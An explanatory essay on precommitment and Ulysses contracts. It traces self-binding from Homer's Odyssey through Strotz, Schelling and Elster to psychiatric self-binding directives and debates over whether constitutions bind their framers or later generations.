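# Precommitment and Ulysses contracts: can power holders bind their future selves?

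## What does it mean to bind your future self?

In precommitment, or self-binding, a person removes or delays an option they expect to find tempting later, or makes it less attractive. Economists use the idea to explain why people put money into savings accounts that restrict withdrawals, psychiatrists use it to plan care for illnesses that come and go, and political theorists have used it to explain constitutions. A Ulysses contract is a precommitment in which a person authorises others to overrule that person's later wishes.

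Precommitment and Ulysses contracts are ideas from the study of individuals. They are harder to apply to a power holder, meaning a ruler, legislature, state or company whose choices others can't easily check. Kings have sworn to respect the law, parliaments have passed statutes they declared permanent, and AI companies have written charters and safety pledges about systems they had not yet built. Whether such limits can hold against someone strong enough to break them depends on a few details of how the limits work, most of which appear in the story that gave the Ulysses contract its name.

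### The ropes and the crew

In Book XII of Homer's *The Odyssey* (A. S. Kline's 2004 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with beeswax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the men must first tie him hand and foot to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. He passes these orders on. When the singing starts, he wants to go to it and signals with his face for the crew to free him, but two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, add more rope.

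Ulysses's plan has four parts. He foresees a particular temptation, he decides what to do about it before it begins, the ropes stop him from acting on it, and the crew won't obey his later order to release him. The crew matters at least as much as the ropes, since a captain can have knots untied. His men hold out because the wax in their ears keeps the temptation from them too, and because he has told them beforehand which of his two orders to follow.

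In the same book, another attempt at binding fails. The ship lands on an island where the sun god Helios keeps his cattle. Ulysses knows that harming the cattle means shipwreck, so he makes his men swear not to touch them. They keep the oath while the bread and wine last. Then bad winds trap them for a month, the food runs out, and Eurylochus, the man who tightened the ropes, persuades the others that drowning is a better death than starving. The oath failed even though the penalty for breaking it was real (Zeus later destroys the ship), because the men feared hunger more.

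An oath is a promise that gives someone else a claim on you, but it doesn't by itself remove the forbidden option. An intention has even less outside support, though philosophers disagree about how little. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a modern Ulysses who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, having decided to wave to his friends and keep going. Verbeek argues that once Ulysses has settled on this plan, it would be irrational for him to reopen the question without new information. But he can still walk into the bar. Verbeek contrasts this with the stricter view of the social theorist Jon Elster, on which people bind themselves only by acting in advance to reduce their later options. The definition used here is slightly wider than Elster's formal one because it includes penalties and delays, which make an option worse without removing it.

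Predicting what your future self will do is different from binding it, and prediction alone can backfire. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, describes a bottle of wine that would give 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after. A naive owner plans to wait for the 9 but gives in and drinks it in the second year. A more self-aware owner foresees this and rules out the third year. Next year's 5, discounted for the wait, then looks slightly worse than 2.75 today, so he opens the bottle at once. He gets less pleasure than the naive owner because he foresees his weakness but has no device to guard against it, such as asking the seller to store the bottle.

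### Why a good plan comes undone

The economist Robert Strotz gave the problem its first formal treatment. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who has chosen the best possible plan of spending over time will stick to it when free to reconsider, supposing that nothing unexpected has happened. Usually not, he found. In his model a person standing at time $\tau$ chooses a consumption path $C(t)$ to maximise

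$$\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction felt at each moment and $\lambda$ is the weight given to it. The weight depends on how far away the moment is from now. As $\tau$ moves forward the weights slide along with it, and the relative importance of two future dates can change just because both have come closer. Strotz proved that plans survive this in only one case, $\lambda(t)=k^t$, where the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Then 1957 matters relative to 1958 by the same ratio whether the year is 1956 or 1957. With any other weighting the person faces time inconsistency: a plan that is best when made stops being best for the planner when the time comes to carry it out.

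In an example from Elster, a reward $t$ periods away is worth $1/(1+t)$ of its full value today, and someone must choose between 10 units at time 5 and 30 units at time 10. The last column below adds a penalty of 6, imposed immediately on anyone who takes the early reward.

| Time of judging | Early reward (10) | Late reward (30) | Early reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.73 | 0.67 |
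| 3 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 1.33 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.29 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

At the start the person sincerely intends to wait. At time 3.5 they value the two rewards equally, and after that they prefer the early one, though neither reward has changed. An immediate penalty above 5 for taking the early reward restores the plan, because it brings that reward's value at time 5 below the late reward's value of 5. If the penalty works, the person never incurs it. A penalty delayed until time 10 would have to exceed 30, because the person would discount it by the same factor of six as the late reward.

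Strotz saw two strategies for someone who notices this pattern. One is precommitment, either irrevocable or through "contriving a penalty for his future self". The other, which he called consistent planning, is to give up the ideal plan and pick the best one that the later self will follow. He thought precommitment would be the better strategy if the future were certain. Since it isn't, people also pay to keep their options open, and he thought this was why precommitment is not more common. The same trade-off arises with any proposal for a permanent rule to govern circumstances that nobody can foresee.

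### Binding yourself to move someone else

Strotz's planner wants to control a later self, whereas the economist Thomas Schelling was interested in people who give up options to change what somebody else does. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) presents the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to ...". For example, a house may be worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves nothing, because both of them know that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse to pay it, and the seller can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

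The bet only works if the seller can see it. Schelling himself pointed out that the seller can also get around it by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. His remedies were to make the third party hard to reach, to bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much, or to use an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. All three remedies concern whoever holds the bet, not the buyer's own resolve.

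Schelling eventually brought the two uses together. According to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024), he worked out the tactic for negotiations such as those over American foreign aid, extended it to military conflict after joining the strategists at the RAND Corporation in 1957, and in the 1970s applied it to people struggling with addiction, whom he modelled as two selves in a standoff. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes the two uses as strategic and non-strategic precommitment. A single act can be both. For example, a government may give up control of its currency because it fears its own weakness before an election and also wants to reassure lenders.

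### Reasons and devices

*Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, lists passion, preference change and two kinds of time inconsistency as reasons for self-binding. Passion is the classical case. The Roman philosopher Seneca described people who can't hold their wine and ask their friends beforehand to take them away from the feast. Preferences can also change without any loss of reason, as with Verbeek's office worker, who expects that near the bar he will care more about beer than about dinner. The first kind of time inconsistency is the discounting problem above. Elster's everyday example is a patient who books a dentist appointment for April 1 and cancels it on March 30 by inventing a funeral. The second kind arises between people, as with the house buyer, whose threat to walk away is worth making but not worth carrying out.

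The earlier self isn't always the wiser one. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but can see from older boys that he will change his mind. Mark has no reason to bind himself, because what is good for him will change as well. Sometimes the earlier self is the heated one. Elster reports that many Belgians after the Second World War wanted quick trials for collaborators because they knew from the previous war that the public appetite for severe sentences would fade.

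The most direct precommitment device is to remove the option, as savers do when they join a Christmas club that forbids early withdrawals. Adding a penalty is more common. Charles de Gaulle told all his friends that he was giving up smoking, so that a relapse would embarrass him. Someone who drinks on impulse can impose a delay by keeping the liquor in a safe with a timer. Avoiding information works when the temptation depends on a cue. Wax kept Ulysses' crew from hearing the Sirens, and Elster gives the example of a dieter who picks a restaurant where nobody wheels round a dessert trolley.

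Real arrangements often mix these. Elster describes an addiction centre in Denver that invited doctors with a cocaine habit to write a letter to the state medical board, confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licences. The centre held the letter and posted it if the doctor tested positive. A doctor could withdraw and get the letter back, but only after two weeks' notice, and a doctor who rescinded the notice had to start the two weeks again to withdraw later. Many patients gave notice, but none let the two weeks run out. A commitment can therefore still work if it has an exit, provided that leaving takes longer than the craving lasts.

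### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

The clearest real counterpart to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast is the self-binding directive, which people with bipolar or psychotic disorders can use to arrange their own compulsory treatment. The patient writes it while well, knowing from earlier episodes that they will refuse help when ill. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, which can cover involuntary admission as well as treatment, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. The clinicians fill the role of the crew, since they don't share the illness or take orders from the patient.

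Few legal systems explicitly provide for self-binding directives in mental healthcare. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, and the rules are now in the Dutch act on compulsory mental healthcare. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) explains that patients can consent in advance to specific treatments. A directive that refuses treatment is weaker because clinicians may override it if the person poses a risk of harm and meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. However, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) reports that very few people complete a directive and that clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one.

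Patients seem to like the idea more than those figures suggest. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a 2017 survey of 932 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Some 77% endorsed self-binding, 13% were ambivalent and 10% rejected it. Of the 565 who gave usable written reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those said that illness distorts their thinking and the well self should decide. The 77% is probably on the high side, because the response rate was only about 5.6% and the question began by telling people that some consider the idea a good one. Still, most of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third reported involuntary detention, so many were judging the idea from experience.

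In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Most of the survey's respondents would find that easy to answer, but the 65 who rejected self-binding would not. Of those 65, 40% said their thinking when unwell was valid too, and others worried that a directive would go out of date after they had changed their minds for good reasons.

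### When the one to be bound holds power

A patient deals with a ward, staff and a legal system that the patient doesn't run, but a power holder may command the people who are meant to enforce the commitment. Ulysses also commanded his crew. His plan worked because they couldn't hear the song and he had told them beforehand to ignore any later order to release him. A president's officials can be swayed by the same temptations as the president, who can often dismiss them. Much therefore depends on finding an outside enforcer, a person or body that the committed party cannot command, replace or ignore.

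Power holders are usually groups, and some members of a group can bind others. Schelling described union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders can no longer settle for less. This can make a commitment stronger, but it also makes "self-binding" a doubtful name for it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster says he came to see constitution-making as closer to binding other people.

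Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. Each brother cares about the others, but in different proportions. The current head can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can spend heavily on his favourites while he is still in charge. The brother who inherits a trust never agreed to it, and he may simply have different favourites rather than a weakness of will that the trust would correct.

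## Do constitution-makers bind themselves or only others?

Strotz's eldest brother ties up money that his own family will inherit, whereas people who write a constitution bind strangers, most of them not yet born. Yet writers have long described constitutions as a nation's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes an early version from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that kings usually tell their judges to apply the law even against the king's own later commands, just as Ulysses told his crew to ignore him. On this view, a minister who refuses an unlawful order is still obeying the king, because the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees.

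The comparison suits Spinoza's king fairly well, because he is one man giving orders about his own future orders. It is much less clear that it suits an assembly legislating for a whole society. Elster thought in 1979 that it did, at least in part, but by 2000 he had mostly changed his mind.

### Elster's view in 1979

Elster's book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is mainly about individuals. He wanted to show that someone who knows he is weak-willed can still act rationally by indirect means. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out the five conditions that Elster placed on self-binding:

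1. The person takes one decision now in order to make another decision more likely later.
2. If the act changes the later options, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
3. The decision must set off some causal process in the external world.
4. Taking the decision now must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
5. The person must do something, since merely failing to act doesn't count.

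The first condition rules out a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident. The third rules out private resolutions, which Elster called "decisions to decide". Someone whose willpower has failed many times has little reason to rely on it again, so he needs something outside himself to hold him to his decision.

Constitutions seemed like plausible examples of self-binding because a founding assembly acts on purpose, forbids certain laws, and sets up courts and amendment rules that continue after it disbands. Protecting unpopular opinions is also easier before anyone has voiced one. Elster's examples were independent central banks and periodic elections. He argued that if voters could recall their representatives at any moment, policy would keep changing direction and nobody could carry out a plan. Fixed terms prevent this, and he suggested reading them as "the electorate's method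 of binding itself". He also considered holding elections at random intervals, because politicians who know the date can put unpopular measures at the start of their term and popular ones at the end.

Elster gave all this little space in the book, and he warned at the time that the idea of a society binding "itself" was open to dispute. He later decided that he had still taken the idea too seriously.

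### Seip's objection

The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, a friend and mentor, influenced Elster's thinking by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) calls the remark too stark but thinks it is closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses bound others as well as himself, since he had himself tied up and put wax in the rowers' ears.

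Elster gives the argument behind this change of mind in *Ulises revisitado*, a self-critical essay whose main points reappear in the 2000 book. He imagines framers who decide by simple majority that property rights shall limit legislation, and that only two-thirds of a later legislature may change this. The majority has bound the minority who voted against, even though it looks like a society restraining itself. If few people can vote, the framers' majority may also represent a minority of the population, one that wants protection before the suffrage widens.

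Universal suffrage doesn't remove the problem, because a majority that expects to shrink has a reason to make its decisions harder to repeal. Suppose 51% of the framers favour the property clause and use their majority to require 67% for repeal. If the clause later loses a third of its supporters, leaving 34% in favour, the other 66% still can't repeal it. The supporters would have protected the clause without giving up anything they wanted to do.

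A defender might answer that individuals are divided too. A drinker who locks up his liquor sets one part of himself against another, and nobody denies that he is binding himself. Elster accepts this about individuals but thinks society is different because it has "neither an ego nor an id", a phrase Rothwell quotes from the 2000 book. A person has a part that can plan ahead and restrain the other parts, but no group in a society has an inherent claim to that role. Educated elites used to assume that the role was theirs and that they should restrain the passions of the majority. Elster thinks that groups who claim to speak for everyone's long-term interest today are usually being opportunistic.

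Elster also doubts that constitutions can bind anyone. A man who inherits a fortune can buy a certificate that he can't cash for a year, and the bank will hold him to it. Elster finds no comparable outside enforcer for a society, except international bodies with enforcement powers, such as the International Monetary Fund, and he later conceded that even these can only deter a society from breaking a commitment. Most constitutions make change difficult but not impossible. Even when a clause is supposed to be unchangeable, people can act outside the constitution. Charles de Gaulle did something close to this when he introduced direct election of the French president. Instead of using either of the constitution's two amendment procedures, he went straight to a referendum under an article that most lawyers thought didn't apply to constitutional amendments.

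A ruler with no rivals is even less able to bind himself. When China freed its agriculture in the 1980s, farmers couldn't tell whether the new policy would last, and many spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them. The leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but according to Elster they could not make such a promise believable, because they held all the power and so could not make themselves unable to interfere.

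### What framers want

Even if a society could bind itself, its framers might have other aims. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, a 1995 lecture on assemblies in Europe and North America, Elster sorts their motives into interest, passion and reason. Personal interest matters least, but it sometimes has an effect. In 1992, for example, Czech deputies gave themselves such strong immunity from prosecution that, as Elster puts it, they used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties.

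Group interest matters far more. Large parties want majority voting and small ones want proportional representation. Institutional interests matter too. In Eastern Europe after 1989, constituent assemblies created parliaments with the same number of chambers, one or two, as they had themselves. The Czech Republic was the exception, which Elster attributes to a bribe. Members of the federal parliament were promised seats in the new senate if they voted to dissolve the federation. The Czech deputies then broke the promise, and three years later nobody had scheduled senate elections.

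Framers rarely admit to such motives in public. A large party says that the country needs stable government, and a small one says that every opinion deserves a voice. Speeches about a people wisely restraining itself are therefore weak evidence that it is doing so. But Elster rejects the cynical view that all talk of the public interest is a disguise, because if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain by appealing to it.

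### What Elster still accepts

Elster kept the idea of constitutional precommitment but separated three uses of it, which he calls functional, explanatory and normative. The functional use concerns whether an arrangement has good restraining effects, regardless of who set it up or why. The explanatory use concerns whether the people who voted for it meant to restrict themselves, or others who would later be in their position. The normative use concerns whether a new restriction, such as a balanced-budget rule, would be desirable.

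He now thinks his mistake in 1979 was to slide from the functional use to the explanatory one. Periodic elections may protect voters from their own impulsiveness, but no electorate ever introduced them for that purpose. If voters lost the power to recall representatives at will, the reason probably has more to do with what politicians wanted. The functional account can still explain why an institution lasts. For instance, the usual justifications for a second chamber have changed over time, and some have little to do with why it was first set up.

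Elster does accept a few cases as intentional self-binding. He calls the Hungarian assembly's decision in 1989–90 to create a strong constitutional court an explicit example, since the court could strike down parliament's own laws. Romania's 1991 assembly, by contrast, let parliament overrule the court. But in the 1995 lecture Elster allows that the Hungarian deputies may not have foreseen how strong their court would become, in which case they gave away more power than they intended.

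Another case is the Czech constitution's ban on government instructions to the central bank. The government comes from the parliamentary majority, so the majority was restricting its own ministers. Elster explains why they might want that. A government announces that it will keep inflation at zero. If unions and employers believe this and agree on modest wages, the government can then expand the money supply, which lowers real wages and creates jobs. But unions and employers can anticipate this, so they settle on higher wages to compensate, and prices rise without any increase in employment. The government would have done better if it had been unable to inflate. In the terms of Elster's 2003 article, the ban is strategic precommitment because it aims to change what unions and employers do.

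The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi object that the forces that push a state into bad decisions will also push it into bad commitments. Elster thinks this can't be true in general. In the bank example, the ministers may care only about the public good and still end up with a bad result because they have no way to commit themselves. The objection does seem right where the bad decisions come from lobbying or prejudice, since the lobbyists will also take an interest in the constitution.

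Restraining passion is the main reason for individuals to bind themselves, as Ulysses did, but Elster now ranks it as the least important reason for constitutions. He ranks stability first, because people invest and plan more readily when basic rules don't keep changing. Requiring large majorities to change the rules helps keep them stable. It can also prevent cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and yet another prefers C to A, so that no outcome is ever settled. Elster notes that a 64% rule guarantees there will be no cycles, under fairly weak assumptions about what voters want. He ranks overcoming time inconsistency second, as with the central bank.

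### Philadelphia and Paris

The two founding assemblies that Elster discusses most are the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which drafted the American constitution, and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91. Both provide plenty of evidence for Seip's claim. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the French assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. Remembering this, the deputies wrote a constitution in 1791 that barred the executive from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without the legislature's consent. The rule protected the legislature by restricting the king, who had no part in the decision because he could veto laws but not the constitution itself.

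The framers at Philadelphia often sought to bind future majorities. The delegate Gouverneur Morris argued for a strong presidential veto by warning that the lower house might otherwise print paper money, hand out largesse, or cancel debts. Because Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, congressional majorities sympathetic to debtors lost options, and creditors stood to gain. Elster quotes the historian Thornton Anderson, who held that the framers were defending property against the propertyless majorities they expected. Many framers would have said that they were protecting the majority from its own passions. Elster replies that this isn't self-binding either, since a minority that restrains a majority is restraining other people, whether or not it does them good.

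According to Elster, few historians would now defend the old thesis that the delegates acted mainly out of economic self-interest, though statistical work suggests that such interests partly explain their votes. Some delegates argued against the interests of their own states. When Elbridge Gerry proposed a cap on new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones, Roger Sherman answered that the delegates' grandchildren might well live in the west. George Mason went further and said that new states should have equal status because it was right, even if this hurt the old ones.

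The delegates did bind themselves in one respect, by agreeing at the outset of the convention to keep their debates secret. James Madison later explained that members who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it, whereas in private they could change their minds when they heard a better argument. This counts against Seip, because the delegates were restricting themselves to guard against their own vanity. The rule also helped them in other ways. Elster thinks that secrecy makes discussion more honest but also makes hard bargaining easier. The constitution included a bargain between the slave states and the trading states, and enslaved people, who had more at stake in it than anyone, had no delegates at the convention.

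The same delegates largely ignored the limits others had placed on them. The Continental Congress had told them to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution instead. The existing rules required approval by the legislatures of all the states, but the delegates sent the document to state conventions and declared that nine states would be enough. "A constraint that can be ignored is no constraint," Elster remarks. Having just ignored such limits themselves, the delegates could hardly be certain that their successors would respect the ones in the new constitution.

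The best French candidate for self-binding is the 1791 vote in which the assembly, on a proposal by Maximilien Robespierre, barred its own members from the next legislature. Elster reads this as the deputies trying to shield themselves from institutional interest. Deputies who expected to sit in the new parliament would have a motive to make it powerful, and the ban reduced that motive. The deputies gave up their eligibility for seats, and the public was supposed to benefit.

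The case is weaker than it first appears. The assembly had already decided in 1789 to have a single chamber and to deny the king an absolute veto, so a ban adopted in 1791 couldn't have influenced those choices. A majority also imposed the ban on everyone, including deputies who wanted to stay. It most hurt those with the best chance of winning a seat, while outsiders gained several hundred vacancies. It also covered only one legislature, and Robespierre won a seat in the following one, the National Convention of 1792. Still, some deputies who voted for the ban gave up a seat they could probably have kept, so they are exceptions to Seip's "never".

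A better exception is the law that Václav Havel and his advisers in Civil Forum wrote for Czechoslovakia's first free elections after the fall of communism. A majority system would have let them win overwhelmingly, as Solidarity had done in Poland in June 1989, and Havel liked such systems because they let voters choose individuals over parties. Civil Forum nevertheless chose proportional representation so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have a voice in the assembly. It thus lost seats to its rivals under a rule it had written itself. One of Havel's collaborators told Elster that history would see the decision as either the glory or the weakness of the revolution.

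### Were the framers sober?

The most popular defence of constitutional self-binding is that constitutions are chains that Peter sober puts on Peter drunk. In 1871, the American senator John Potter Stockton similarly spoke of men who bind themselves in their sane moments against a day of frenzy. Elster's 2003 article examines this traditional claim, which treats precommitment as a calm decision that prevents impassioned ones later. His earlier work on constitution-making gives good reasons to doubt that framers fit this description.

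Elster identifies at least seven waves of constitution-making since the late eighteenth century, and almost all the constitutions followed a crisis such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's constitution of 1974 is a rare exception. The French framers of 1791 were "not famous for their sobriety", and their constitution, with one chamber and no judicial review, did little to slow an excited majority. Some of them were also afraid, because radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, which let spectators note who had opposed the radicals and circulate the names in Paris. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat both an absolute royal veto and a second chamber, even though a second chamber might have restrained later majorities acting on similarly strong emotions.

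Prejudice is also a passion, and framers may feel it as strongly as the people they are writing for. In Bulgaria, where feeling against the Turkish-speaking minority ran high, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting in 1990–91, and Elster judges that the result gave minorities the weakest protection of any new East European constitution. Even that protection came largely from outside pressure by the Council of Europe. He concludes that framers may guard against a sudden passion but can't be expected to guard against a permanent one, since they share it.

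One remedy Elster has considered is to have a constitution take effect only ten years after its adoption. The framers would then know less about how it would affect their own parties, and they might write fairer rules. Elster himself calls this utopian, because countries write constitutions when they urgently need them.

In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher János Kis (2009) tries to justify constitutional precommitment without relying on a calm earlier self. He is responding to a dispute between Stephen Holmes and Jeremy Waldron over whether democracy is compatible with such precommitment. He argues that a community can have reason to commit to a procedure that is more likely than its rivals to produce correct decisions, even if nobody's judgment is ever clouded. He also addresses Elster's point that society isn't a self. Following Holmes, he says that a collection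 of people becomes a collective agent only once it has settled on a way of making decisions. If so, we can't find a collective self that wrote the constitution because the constitution helped to create that self.

This works better for rules of procedure than for the property clause in Elster's example. A people needs some way of counting votes before it can decide anything, and everyone who wants decisions has a reason to accept one. But a people can make decisions without requiring a two-thirds majority to change property rights, and the framers who wanted that requirement could have belonged to the same collective agent without it.

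### Does a commitment need an outside cause?

Rothwell thinks that Elster gave up too much. She points out that in his 1979 book he never required commitments to make anything physically impossible. He described a smoker who tells his friends that he has quit. The smoker can still light up, but he will hear sarcastic comments if he does. Elster thought then that changing the rewards in this way was among the most useful methods, and that physical restraint was often impractical or too costly. By 2000, she argues, he was asking constitutions to tie hands as literally as Ulysses's crew did, which no document can do.

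Rothwell seems to be right on this point. If making an act politically harder is enough, constitutions can bind. Under Norway's central bank law, for example, the government may instruct the bank but must tell parliament when it does. Elster describes this as a device for making interference politically harder. But this kind of binding still depends on other people. The smoker can't order his friends to keep quiet, and a government that breaks a constitutional rule faces consequences only if voters, judges or members of parliament are willing to impose them.

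Rothwell argues more broadly that people can have commitments they never chose. She draws on the philosopher Sam Shpall, who describes a man, Adam, who believes that everything in the Bible is true and that the Bible says the world was created in six days. Adam chose these beliefs, but they commit him to the conclusion that the world was created in six days whether he likes it or not. Rothwell wants to loosen the link between commitment and choice further than Shpall does, so that a constitution can commit citizens who had no say in it. She accepts that this is undemocratic and regards that as the point of having a constitution.

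If Rothwell is right, later citizens have real constitutional commitments, and Elster was wrong if he thought that a commitment must be self-imposed to count. But Seip was talking about what people in politics try to do, and Rothwell's argument doesn't show that the framers were trying to restrict themselves. She has shown how people might inherit a commitment, but not whether anyone had a right to hand it down to them.

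### Whose options did it remove?

These disputes suggest a fairly simple way to read a founding document. For each clause, the reader can ask what someone could have done without it, and who that person would have been when the temptation arose. If they helped write the clause, or the writers expected to be in their place, the clause is self-binding. If they were opponents or successors, the clause restrains somebody else, which may still be a good idea but needs a different defence. A company's charter can be read the same way, since its founders may be limiting future managers and shareholders more than themselves.

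Who can remove a constraint also matters. Under the statute that governed Poland's constitutional court after communism fell, parliament needed a two-thirds majority to overrule the court. But a simple majority could change the statute, so the two-thirds requirement constrained it very little.

A clause's stated purpose shouldn't settle whether its makers are binding themselves or others. A Norwegian party once proposed, unsuccessfully, a constitutional amendment to set aside oil revenue above a certain level for future pensions. The amendment would mostly have denied the money to politicians in future parliaments, although it looked like a rich country protecting itself from its own extravagance. The declared aim was to look after later generations, but Elster thinks the more important motive was to attract older voters.

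## When is it right to bind later decision-makers?

Elster questions whether founders bind themselves, but his doubts don't settle whether they have any right to bind others, such as the future politicians the Norwegian pension clause would have restrained. Even if founders have that right, a rule can be so strict that it does more damage than giving in to the temptation would have done.

### The claims of the living

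In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and he concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after that time. He thought it wasn't enough that later people could repeal laws they disliked, because factions and procedural checks can keep a law in force long after most people have turned against it.

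Thomas Paine made a similar complaint in *Rights of Man* (1791). The English parliament of 1689 had pledged that its posterity would obey the crown forever, and Paine thought it insolent to want to govern from beyond the grave. In *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, Strauss (2003) asks why people who lived long ago, in a very different world, should rule Americans today through a document they wrote.

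The political theorist Stephen Holmes gave an influential answer in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* (1988). He argues that many constitutional rules enable people to act, and so aren't chains of the kind Rousseau described when he called it absurd for the will to chain itself for the future. The rules of grammar restrict how we can combine words, but without them nobody could say anything complicated. Rules about who votes and what counts as passing a law similarly enable a people to make decisions. Even the separation of powers, which looks like a restraint on government, lets officials specialise and makes clear which job belongs to whom.

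On this view, a generation that had to start again every nineteen years would be less free than one that inherited a working system, because it would spend much of its time arguing about procedure. Madison had already made a similar point to Jefferson. In a less famous reply, which Wurman highlights in *A Debt Against the Living*, Madison argued that the dead have made improvements, including the constitution, and that the living owe a debt for the benefits. Holmes also points out that one generation may restrain the next to protect a third. If the founders forbid their children to abolish elections, their grandchildren will still have elections. Jefferson should find this hard to dismiss, since he didn't want any generation to rule another.

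Holmes's argument works well for voting procedures, and it can be stretched to cover free speech, because voters can't sensibly replace a government that nobody may criticise. It fits other limits less well. Holmes himself quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1943 that a bill of rights exists to place certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities and officials", which takes power away from majorities. The grammar comparison also doesn't explain why constitutional rules should be hard to change, since speakers change their grammar all the time without any special procedure.

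### Waldron and the locked library

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks Holmes is no longer talking about precommitment. In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), and in a 1999 book that took up the same argument, Waldron separates precommitment from what he calls procedural pre-decision. A community that agrees to vote by majority will accept whatever result comes out, whereas Ulysses wanted to rule out one particular result, as do people who entrench a list of rights.

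Defenders of entrenchment often describe it as something citizens do together. Rothwell quotes the philosopher Samuel Freeman, who calls a constitution a "rational and shared precommitment". Waldron doubts that it is shared. Ulysses is one man in two conditions, and both before and after the voyage he could say which one he trusted. Citizens may disagree for decades about what free speech covers without any of them being in an altered state. If a majority has become a minority twenty years later, people have changed their minds or died, but they haven't necessarily lost their reason. A majority that entrenches its view, like the framers in Elster's property example, settles the later disagreement in its own favor in advance.

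Waldron gives the example of Bridget, a woman who has struggled with religious doubt. She settles on a faith, locks up her books of theological controversy, and gives the key to a friend with instructions never to return it. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who refuses is taking sides between two of Bridget's considered opinions, unlike a friend who keeps a drunk man's car keys.

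He has further objections, which Kis sets out in his defence of precommitment. If the danger is a brief panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it and still leave the majority in charge afterwards. Ulysses also gave his crew an exact order, whereas a court has to work out what an abstract phrase such as "equal protection" requires, so judges exercise their own judgment in a way the crew did not. The founders may have adopted the limits democratically, but a people can vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic, an objection that *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) summarises before trying to answer it.

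### How far Kis rescues the model

Kis accepts that citizens aren't like Ulysses and judges aren't like his crew. But he notices that the same objections apply to elected parliaments, which Waldron defends. Members of parliament are a tiny part of the population, most citizens may disagree with what they decide, and voters can't give them binding orders. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives isn't free. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to explain how a community can hand decisions to people who use their own judgment and still govern itself.

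Kis's explanation has two parts. The first is that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions. He tests this against Condorcet's jury theorem, which seems to favour direct votes by the whole population. According to the theorem, if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. For example, if 101 people are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But one voter among millions has little reason to study a complicated question, and poorly informed people often make the same mistake. If a shared misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 45%, the majority of the 101 is right only about 16% of the time. Representatives have more reason to inform themselves, since it is their job and their votes might matter.

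Representatives' own weakness is that they want to be re-elected. A party may believe that a popular measure violates a minority's rights and still vote for it, because it thinks its rivals would do even more harm in office. Judges who don't depend on votes don't face this choice. An individual can also bring a case to court even if her group is too small for any party to care about.

The second part is control. Voters can't instruct their representatives in advance, but they can remove them later. Likewise, a legislature that can't instruct a constitutional court can amend the constitution, or pass a revised version of a law the court struck down and see whether the judges accept it. Kis thinks amendment should be difficult but possible for a broad and lasting coalition.

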